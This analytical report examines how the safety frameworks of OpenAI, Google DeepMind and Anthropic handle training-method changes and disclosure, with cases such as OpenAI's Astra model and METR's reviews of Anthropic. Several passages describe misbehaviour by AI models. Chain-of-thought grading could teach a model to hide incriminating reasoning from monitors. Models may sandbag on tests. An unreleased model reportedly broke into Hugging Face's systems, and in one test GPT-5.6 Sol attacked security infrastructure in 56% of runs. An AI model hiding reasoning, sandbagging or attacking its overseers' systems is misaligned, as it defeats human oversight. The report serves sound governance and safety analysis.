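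These triggers are somewhat circular, because a company has to measure a model's capability to find out whether it must test it fully. All three companies deal with this by using a simpler preliminary check or a forecast. That works if the check measures the right abilities, but general benchmarks could miss the improvement from a method that mainly affects, say, a model's advice on laboratory procedures.

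One advantage of the older numerical triggers was that violations were clear. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. Nobody could determine as precisely whether a model is "significantly more capable" or has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, as the newer triggers require.

### Changes that capability triggers miss

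Suppose a company repeats the RL stage from the worked example with the same tasks and compute, but lets the grader see the chain of thought. The new model's scores are identical to the old one's, so $K = 1$. But the model may have learned to leave incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought, which would make a monitor that reads it less reliable.

None of the 2x, 4x and 6x triggers would apply. OpenAI's old condition probably wouldn't apply either, since giving a grader access to more text is hardly a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google's framework normally wouldn't require a full assessment, because benchmark results are unchanged. OpenAI's second version would require testing if the company released the model as a new frontier model, but those tests measure biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, which haven't changed.

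Some other clauses could apply. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. If a Safeguards Report relied on readable reasoning, one could also argue that it no longer addresses the risk, which would bring the new model back within the framework's scope. Google DeepMind periodically assesses misalignment risk once a model is good enough at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight, and these assessments may consider the model's alignment as well as its abilities. Anthropic's policy is the least exposed to the problem because of its internal trigger based on risk and its regular reports.

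But all of these clauses depend on the company noticing that something has become worse. CoT grading could make that harder, because a safety team that saw fewer signs of deception in the reasoning might conclude that the model had improved. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than in real use, could have a similar effect. If a new training method made a model more likely to sandbag, its measured capability could fall just when the company most needed to test it more carefully. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for further research and says it would respond with better testing techniques or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

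A fairly convincing argument for using capability triggers on weak models is that a model without dangerous abilities can't do severe harm, however misaligned or hard to monitor it is. Google DeepMind reasons this way when it treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable for further development and deployment. The argument fails once a model crosses a threshold, because the company then relies on safeguards to keep the risk low, and some of those safeguards depend on the training method. OpenAI's framework lists faithful, interpretable reasoning as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, and Google's includes chain-of-thought monitoring among its deployment measures.

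A company could use both kinds of trigger by keeping its capability trigger and adding a short rule that it will retest any safeguard whose reliability depends on a part of training that has changed. For CoT grading, this would mean checking whether the monitor still catches known cases of bad behavior. This would take little work compared with a full round of tests, since the company already knows what information its grader receives.

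### Testing a model without disclosing the method

When a training change triggers a safety test, the first people to learn the result are usually inside the company. Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, the team responsible for the tests reported monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and its board. That version allowed redactions even within OpenAI to keep research compartmentalized, so some employees might not have learned that an algorithmic breakthrough had led to a test. Under the second version, the results go into a Capabilities Report for the same group. Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, a similar report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

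None of these clauses requires the company to tell outsiders which condition led to a test. Someone who learned that OpenAI had retested a model in 2024 couldn't have inferred that the company had changed its training method, because a larger training run would also have triggered a retest. Anthropic's 2026 triggers require it to publish a discussion of the model's risks, including how the model's capabilities and propensities affect earlier analyses. But Anthropic could write that a model had become much better at autonomous research without attributing this to a new form of RL.

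The early policies treated training methods as information to protect. Anthropic promised in 2023 that before training its next, more dangerous class of models, it would limit knowledge of its training techniques to employees who needed it, to keep dangerous models from proliferating. The company in the worked example could therefore run every required test and act properly on the results without telling the public that it had added an RL stage. Any duty to disclose that stage would have to come from the separate promises about what companies publish after the tests.

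## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to publish

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each promise to inform outsiders mainly in one short clause, numbered 5.2 in both. OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is about informing the public, while Google DeepMind's, from version 3.1 (April 2026), is mostly about informing governments.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The public | "Appropriate" government authorities |
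| On what occasion | A major deployment | A model at a critical capability level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
| What they receive | The scope of testing, capability results, reasons for deploying and other decisive context, plus safeguards if the model is above the High threshold | Possibly the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk |
| How binding the verb is | "Will" | "Aim to" share, and the information "may include" these items |
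| Deadline | None | None |
| Grounds for withholding | Where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety | Confidentiality, security, and proprietary or sensitive information |
| Does a training change alone trigger it? | No | No |

Under either clause, outsiders learn about a new training method only if it helps explain something else, such as a release, a safeguard or a risk.

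### OpenAI's promise to the public

OpenAI's promise is firmer, because "will" is a stronger commitment than "aim to". But it covers only "major deployments", a term the framework doesn't define. The testing clause has a separate list of covered deployments, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI would have to test such an agent, but could reasonably argue that an internal tool isn't a major deployment and not publish the results.

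The clause also doesn't specify a format or timing. OpenAI normally publishes a system card on the day of release, but a blog post a month later would also satisfy the clause. When OpenAI announced this version of the framework, it promised clearer guidance on how it would "evaluate, govern, and disclose" (OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025)), but the guidance on public disclosure is one bullet point of four sentences.

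OpenAI's own framework allows it to redact or summarize "where necessary", for reasons such as intellectual property and safety. This exception is broader than the one OpenAI accepted at Seoul, which requires a company to weigh commercial harm against the benefit to society. The framework doesn't require any weighing, and OpenAI doesn't promise to mark what it has removed.

OpenAI keeps the fuller record internal, in its Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report must also cover the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. After the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI may bring in outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants them, but it doesn't promise to tell them how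 it trained the model.

OpenAI also promises in the framework to say so publicly if it relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It will also share summaries of its findings on less mature risks, such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards, "where feasible". However, OpenAI could summarize a rise in either risk without mentioning the training method that caused it.

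### When training is "decisive"

The part of OpenAI's clause closest to training methods covers any other context about a model's development that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". How much this requires OpenAI to publish depends on what the decision-makers relied on.

The company in the earlier example added an RL stage and gained 14 points on its tests. If it had made OpenAI's promise and the new model were still below every High threshold, it could release the model based on its scores. The RL stage explains those scores, but the company would have released any model with the same scores, however it was trained. The stage therefore wasn't decisive, and the company wouldn't have to mention it.

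Now suppose the model is above the High threshold for cybersecurity, and the company plans to catch dangerous behavior with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Its safety group decides to trust the monitor because the grader never saw the chain of thought during RL. That fact is arguably part of the safeguard information the company must publish for models above High, so the company would have to disclose what the grader saw unless it could justify a redaction.

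The clause works worst if the grader did see the chain of thought but nobody told the safety group, which then approves the monitor without asking about the grader. Knowing this could well have changed the group's decision, but because it played no part in the decision, the clause, read literally, doesn't cover it. Under that reading, a company that asks fewer questions about its own training has less to publish. "Decisive" could also be read to include anything that would have changed the decision, which would suit the clause's stated purpose of public awareness, but the literal reading is at least as natural.

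The clause now covers more than it did when OpenAI wrote it, although the wording is the same. In April 2025, OpenAI believed that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). For a model above High, OpenAI must publish information about its safeguards. The framework's possible safeguards against a misaligned model include evidence that the model consistently applies human values and follows instructions, both of which result largely from training. So OpenAI now has to publish something about safety training for its strongest models, though not necessarily about the training that made them capable.

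AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the second version, found it clearly better than the first but not "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The disclosure clause has a similar weakness. It doesn't specify how much detail OpenAI must publish, so one sentence on each safeguard would satisfy it.

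### Google DeepMind's aim to inform governments

Google DeepMind's clause applies only if Google judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to "overall public safety". Sharing must also help make frontier AI safer. If these conditions are met, Google "aims" to share relevant information with a government, and it decides which government and which information are appropriate.

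These conditions rarely fit a model that Google releases. The rest of the framework lets Google release a model at a critical level only after judging that safeguards and other considerations have made the remaining risk acceptable. A model with an unmitigated, material risk to public safety should fail that test. If Google follows its own rules, the clause applies mainly to models it hasn't released, or to released models that turn out to be more dangerous than it thought.

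Google's promise to tell governments about dangerous models has some value. For misuse risks such as help with cyberattacks, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release, so it could use a dangerous model internally without them. Governments would want to know about such a model, and OpenAI's clause contains no comparable promise to tell them. There are good reasons to tell a government first, since it can act on the information and publishing an unmitigated weakness could help attackers. But these reasons don't explain why Google's clause promises the public nothing about ordinary releases.

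Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark risks that are significant but less than severe. Google begins periodic assessments of misalignment risk when a model reaches one of these levels. But the disclosure clause mentions only critical levels. If a change in training made chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable, Google's stated aim to inform a government would apply only if the model had also reached a critical level.

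Suppose Google has a model that substantially accelerates AI research, which is a critical level under its framework, and relies on a chain-of-thought monitor to keep the risk acceptable. Google then discovers that training the model with a grader that could see its chain of thought has made the monitor unreliable. The risk could now count as unmitigated, and Google would aim to tell a government. The information it shares "may include" characteristics of the model that are relevant to the risk. Elsewhere in the framework, Google lists provenance among a model's characteristics, so the grader's access to the chain of thought could qualify. But Google could also report that the monitor failed without describing the training that caused the failure, or withhold the cause as proprietary.

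Google makes an even weaker commitment to organizations other than governments, saying only that it "may also consider" disclosing information to them. It promises to review the framework and its adherence to it at least once a year, but the results go to internal governance bodies. The framework doesn't commit Google to publishing model cards, although Google does publish them.

Google has revised the framework more often than this schedule requires, with versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Version 3.1 lists six changes, including the tracked levels, stronger security and a glossary, but none concerns disclosure.

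### GPT-4.1, a model without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card on April 14, 2025, one day before it published the second version of its framework. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. In May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

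The second version would probably have allowed the same decision, because OpenAI could have argued, without contradicting the text, that GPT-4.1 was not a major deployment. Under the trigger clause, OpenAI might not even have had to run the full tests.

Heidecke's argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released o3 with a system card two days after GPT-4.1, and if a stronger model is below a threshold, a weaker one probably is too. But this reasoning doesn't apply to other properties that depend on training, such as bias, where results worsened from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Developers therefore couldn't use results for o3, a reasoning model, to predict how GPT-4.1 would behave on such tests.

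Exempting weaker models also leaves a gap in the disclosure of new training methods. A company may well try a method on a small model first, because this costs less. If the small model isn't a frontier model, the company could release it without describing the method, and the method would no longer be a change by the time the company used it on a frontier model.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

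Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, also without a model card. In early April it told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card in mid-April.

The British lawmakers who protested that August relied on the Seoul commitments. They would have found little to cite in Google's own framework. Version 2.0, in force at the time, had almost the same disclosure clause as version 3.1. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical capability level, so the clause didn't apply, and Google could have published nothing without breaking it. Paragraph VII of the Seoul text commits companies to transparency with the public but sets no deadline, so it was hard to refute Google's reply that it was keeping the commitments.

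Version 3.1 would close part of this gap. It exempts low-risk releases from a full assessment only if they are small, private releases to particular groups, such as trusted testers. Google would therefore have to assess a model before releasing it to the public, even if it called the release experimental, but it still wouldn't have to publish the assessment.

In both episodes, the company used its own label for the release as a reason to publish less or later. OpenAI called its model "not a frontier model", and Google called its release "experimental". An outsider who wanted to dispute these labels would have needed the kind of information that a system card contains.

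### Astra and the update that OpenAI expected to make

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Critical is above High and applies to models that could open a qualitatively new route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

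On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI said it made the announcement because transparency with the public and with safety and security researchers is important, and it did not cite any duty in the framework. The framework's disclosure clause required nothing yet because OpenAI had not decided to deploy Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework did require OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

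Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which gave an unusually detailed account of a change in its training schedule. The company said it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It cited Astra's test results and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

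OpenAI also admitted that it had not previously monitored all training runs in which models use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such RL runs and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

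OpenAI reported that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of its most advanced RL runs. This included improving its reward models, which are learned graders, to better detect and discourage unsafe behavior. Changing what earns a reward is a change in training method, and OpenAI announced it without being obliged to. But OpenAI did not say whether the reward models read the chain of thought. This is important because the new monitoring relies partly on the same reasoning.

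In the same statement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way. OpenAI released Astra before the rewrite was finished. It restarted the large RL run on August 28. On September 1, it designated Astra as Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient under the existing framework, in an announcement that still linked to the April 2025 version. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*.

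OpenAI therefore did not make the update in the order it had expected to. Strictly speaking, it broke no promise, because "expect" is a forecast. It had committed more firmly to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it halted only part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI could answer that Astra was not designated as Critical until September, after it had described the controls in public. That answer is consistent with the text, but it means OpenAI set the standard while it was already preparing the model for release. This removed much of the framework's value, because outsiders had no earlier version of the standard to hold OpenAI to.

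OpenAI appears to have published much more about Astra in September than the disclosure clause requires. It explained why the model met the Critical threshold, described the safeguards, and reported how well they held up. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI (2026) also kept a dated list of amendments to Astra's system card after the release, which the framework doesn't require.

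OpenAI gave less detail about training. It credited Astra's better behavior to work "ranging from pre-training interventions to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning". Since this behavior was one of its reasons for considering the release safe, the changes in grading were arguably decisive context under the clause. Outsiders can learn from this that the grading changed, but not what the graders looked for or what they could read. An evaluator would need those details to judge whether the model had become better behaved or only better at passing the tests.

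### The search for a newer version

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the disclosure clause of April 2025 still applies. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements, and in announcing it OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In September, the company disclosed six new safety incidents and began to introduce a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The disclosure clause does not mention incidents, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has a section on incident response and disclosure as part of its explanation of how the company manages risk from training to deployment.

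OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, is the most relevant sign of what a new version might contain. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice.

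Such a rule would create a duty that applies to the training run itself, whereas duties under the current framework mostly apply when a model is deployed or reaches a capability threshold. Whoever prepared the documentation would have to consider what the run rewards and how reliable the monitors will be afterwards, so the safety group in the earlier example would be less likely to miss a change in the grader's input. Outsiders would benefit directly only if OpenAI also agreed to publish the documentation or show it to a reviewer.

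## What Anthropic publishes, redacts and shows to outside reviewers

Anthropic already shows outsiders some of its internal safety documentation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what its regular Risk Reports must contain, what it may remove before publication, and when an outside organization must read the full text. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest on November 6, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

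Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company "usually" asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

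Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. That date was July 15 for the August 2026 report, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Reports can be up to six months apart, so the public might not read about a training change made on July 16 until seven months later, unless the change led to a model that required a separate analysis.

### What a Risk Report must contain

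In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain which threats it assessed and present its evidence about each model's capabilities and behavior. It must describe its security, deployment and alignment mitigations and discuss how well they work. It must then judge the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

The required items don't include a description of how Anthropic trained the models. The alignment mitigations come closest, since companies align models largely through training. Anthropic must also include "any other considerations material to our risk analysis". This is broader than OpenAI's promise to publish context that was "decisive" for a deployment, because a fact can matter to an analysis without settling the decision. But if Anthropic's analysts never considered what a grader could read, they could leave it out under this requirement too.

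An analysis of misalignment is hard to write without discussing training. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Two of its four supporting claims concern training. One, discussed over about four pages, is that the specific training processes behind these models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The other draws on Anthropic's experience with training processes that it designed adversarially. Anthropic words both claims more weakly than the remaining two, which rest on its experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests.

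The policy also requires Anthropic to either keep to the mitigations it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report, and discuss what they mean for the overall risk. Suppose Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that its graders never see the chain of thought, and gave this as a reason to trust its monitoring. If it later let a grader read the chain of thought, it would have to report the change. The rule would not apply if Anthropic had never described the practice.

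### What Anthropic may remove

Anthropic promises to "aim to minimize" redactions. It gives four reasons for making them, and says the list is not complete: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Intellectual property includes "technical details of our models and training methodologies", so descriptions of training are among the things Anthropic most clearly reserves the right to remove.

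Anthropic must disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version, and it aims to justify each one briefly. This requirement was new in version 3.4, although Anthropic says its previous Risk Report already met it. The contents page of the February 2026 report, for example, lists "[Appendix redacted]" between a section on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it removed some text because the text would increase the risk of misuse or was commercially sensitive. Readers can see that something is missing and roughly why, but they can't tell whether it concerned training.

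The duty to mark redactions doesn't cover evidence that was never in the report. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report, and METR did not review whether the company was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind the report. Similarly, if Anthropic's experts don't describe a training method in their draft, Anthropic has no redaction to mark.

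The current rules are still better for outsiders than version 2 of the policy. Under version 2, according to Anthropic's summary, the company promised to release "key information" about the evaluation and deployment of its models, "not including sensitive details". It also kept a public page with overviews of its internal reports. Anthropic could leave out a sensitive detail about training without telling anyone, and it did not have to publish an overall judgment of the risk. Version 3 requires that judgment, and since July 2026 readers also learn where Anthropic has cut something.

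However, the July revision reduced access inside the company. Until then, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted report. Now Anthropic has to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

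| Reader | Version of the Risk Report |
|---|---|
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The underlying report, with internal feedback |
| At least 200 employees | Unredacted |
| Other regular-clearance employees | Minimally redacted |
| External reviewer, in a full review | Redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it |
| The public | Redacted, with each redaction disclosed |

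Anthropic relies on the 200 employees who read the full text to object if the public version is misleading. They can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These readers are a real check, but Anthropic chooses them, and the policy gives them no right to publish the redacted text.

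### What an outside reviewer sees and may say

An external reviewer needs significant experience testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. It should also understand how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only in response to signs that it is being trained. The reviewer should have reasons to be candid, so its revenue and reputation can't depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

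Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. A reviewer can see more than most Anthropic employees, because Anthropic may redact the reviewer's copy only for legal reasons. But Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, so one organization could read about the training processes and another about the pace of the company's research, without either seeing the whole argument.

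The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where it is wrong and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. The reviewer must also assess the general nature and extent of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are convincing, and whether the company has fairly balanced its own interests against society's interest in transparency. This gives an outsider a check on how Anthropic applies its Seoul commitment to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. The reviewer must also disclose whether any redacted material is important to its disagreements with the report.

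Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, such as intellectual property, national security matters, or a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Suppose a reviewer learns from the full report that a grader read the chain of thought during RL, and Anthropic has cut this from the public version. The reviewer could write that it trusts the monitoring less than Anthropic does, and that a redaction is material to this disagreement. If Anthropic treats its reward design as confidential, the reviewer might not be able to say why. The public would then have a good reason to doubt the monitor, but an engineer trying to fix it or build a better one would not know that a grader had read the chain of thought.

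### The reviews before August 2026

METR has done most of this work. It first reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk from the summer of 2025. METR (2025) obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. In March 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month it tested the company's safeguards directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the internal system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

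METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

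Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. Someone with only the public report would have had little chance of catching the miscounted response, because Anthropic had published a summary of the survey but not the answers.

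### The August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model and that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported both. The disclosure of Model 2 shows a clear advantage of Risk Reports over system cards. A company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so the public might never have received one for Model 2.

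The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review since April 2026, but it had not requested one for this report, according to Mowshowitz. METR still reviewed two sections of the report.

METR had little access for its review of the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. Still, a veto is hard to reconcile with the freedom that the policy gives reviewers in a full external review. The misalignment section also contains Anthropic's claims about its training processes, so METR was checking Anthropic's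 reasoning about training against Anthropic's own description.

METR had much more information when it reviewed the section on automated research, including the private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly has a lot to do with AI doing the research.

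Anthropic's public and private versions gave different impressions of how close AI had come to doubling the speed of the company's research. The commentator Brinsa (2026) compared the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

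The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, at exactly the value where the policy's strictest provisions begin to apply. Nobody outside the company could have known this without a reviewer who had read both versions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR learned all this during a larger investigation, which it published on November 5, 2026. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, and they held about 15 interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. The data METR saw included metrics on pretraining and RL, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D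 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR called this access "unprecedented".

METR's main finding was that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current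 speed-up.

Access to unreleased models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had recently published an estimate of about 1.7 in a system card, and that data on newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at released models could have argued for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence because it considered that evidence confidential and thought it might help competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, the redacted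 material includes the authors' reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

This left the public with METR's conclusions and the benchmark index, which is probably the weaker part of the evidence. Trusting METR is reasonable, since it had no financial stake in the answer and had openly criticized Anthropic's February report. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore lost the chance to interpret it differently. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

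METR's estimate has a consequence for training methods that doesn't depend on the redacted evidence. In the policy's own example, doubled progress means that effective compute grows 81x instead of 9x. If raw compute still grows by its usual 3x, efficiency, which normally also improves by 3x, has to improve by

$$\frac{81}{3} = 27 = 3^3.$$

That amounts to three periods' worth of improvement in methods within one period. Cotra similarly estimates that algorithms and architectures are improving about two to three times as fast as before. So outsiders can roughly estimate how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving without knowing what the improvements are.

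### What follows from crossing the threshold

In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because a doubling counts if Anthropic either observes or expects it.

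This matters for disclosure because Anthropic must complete a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this same threshold. It's unclear whether any current model qualifies, but the better reading is that the review requirement now applies. Anthropic writes in the policy that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models, and outside scrutiny is most useful when progress is unusually fast. Anthropic could still argue that none of its existing models is highly capable, and that a report on them needs no review, because faster progress across the whole company can be enough to cross the threshold and Anthropic attributed its statement partly to unfinished models.

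A report is significantly redacted if the cuts prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with its conclusions. The wording suggests that the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make this judgment alone. A report that removed the same evidence as METR's assessment would almost certainly count as significantly redacted. But the definition covers only redactions. If Anthropic left the evidence out of the draft instead, it could argue that the report was hardly redacted, although the public would know just as little.

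Anthropic had published its last report by mid-August, so the next one is due by about mid-February 2027. If a full review is mandatory, at least one reviewer will see each section with only legal redactions, though Anthropic may split the sections among several reviewers. Under the policy, Anthropic can't restrict what reviewers publish, except for confidential information.

The weakness of this arrangement is that Anthropic itself writes the report, decides whether a model is highly capable and proposes the reviewers. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, almost four months before the company announced that they had. During those months Anthropic was not required to have its August report reviewed. It invited METR to review it anyway, so the delay did little harm in this case. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have used the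 uncertainty about the threshold to put off a review.

Anthropic also says that once the threshold is crossed, it will collect and maintain logs of "all critical AI-development activities". It plans to use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems, and training processes or data that conflict with the constitution, its public statement of how its models should behave. Complete logs would show what each grader could read in each training run. Anthropic and any reviewer with access to the logs could then check the company's statements about training against a record made at the time.

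The public would not see the logs. Anthropic plans to publish their status and any noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one outside party. This passage doesn't make the review depend on how much Anthropic redacts. The analysis looks for conflicts with the constitution rather than for changes themselves, so a new RL algorithm that made reasoning less readable without conflicting with the constitution might never appear among the findings.

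It's also uncertain how firmly Anthropic has committed to the logs. The plan is in a table that, according to a footnote, only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. One of the table's sources is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". If Anthropic fell behind on these goals, it would have to report this in its next Risk Report but would not have to stop training.

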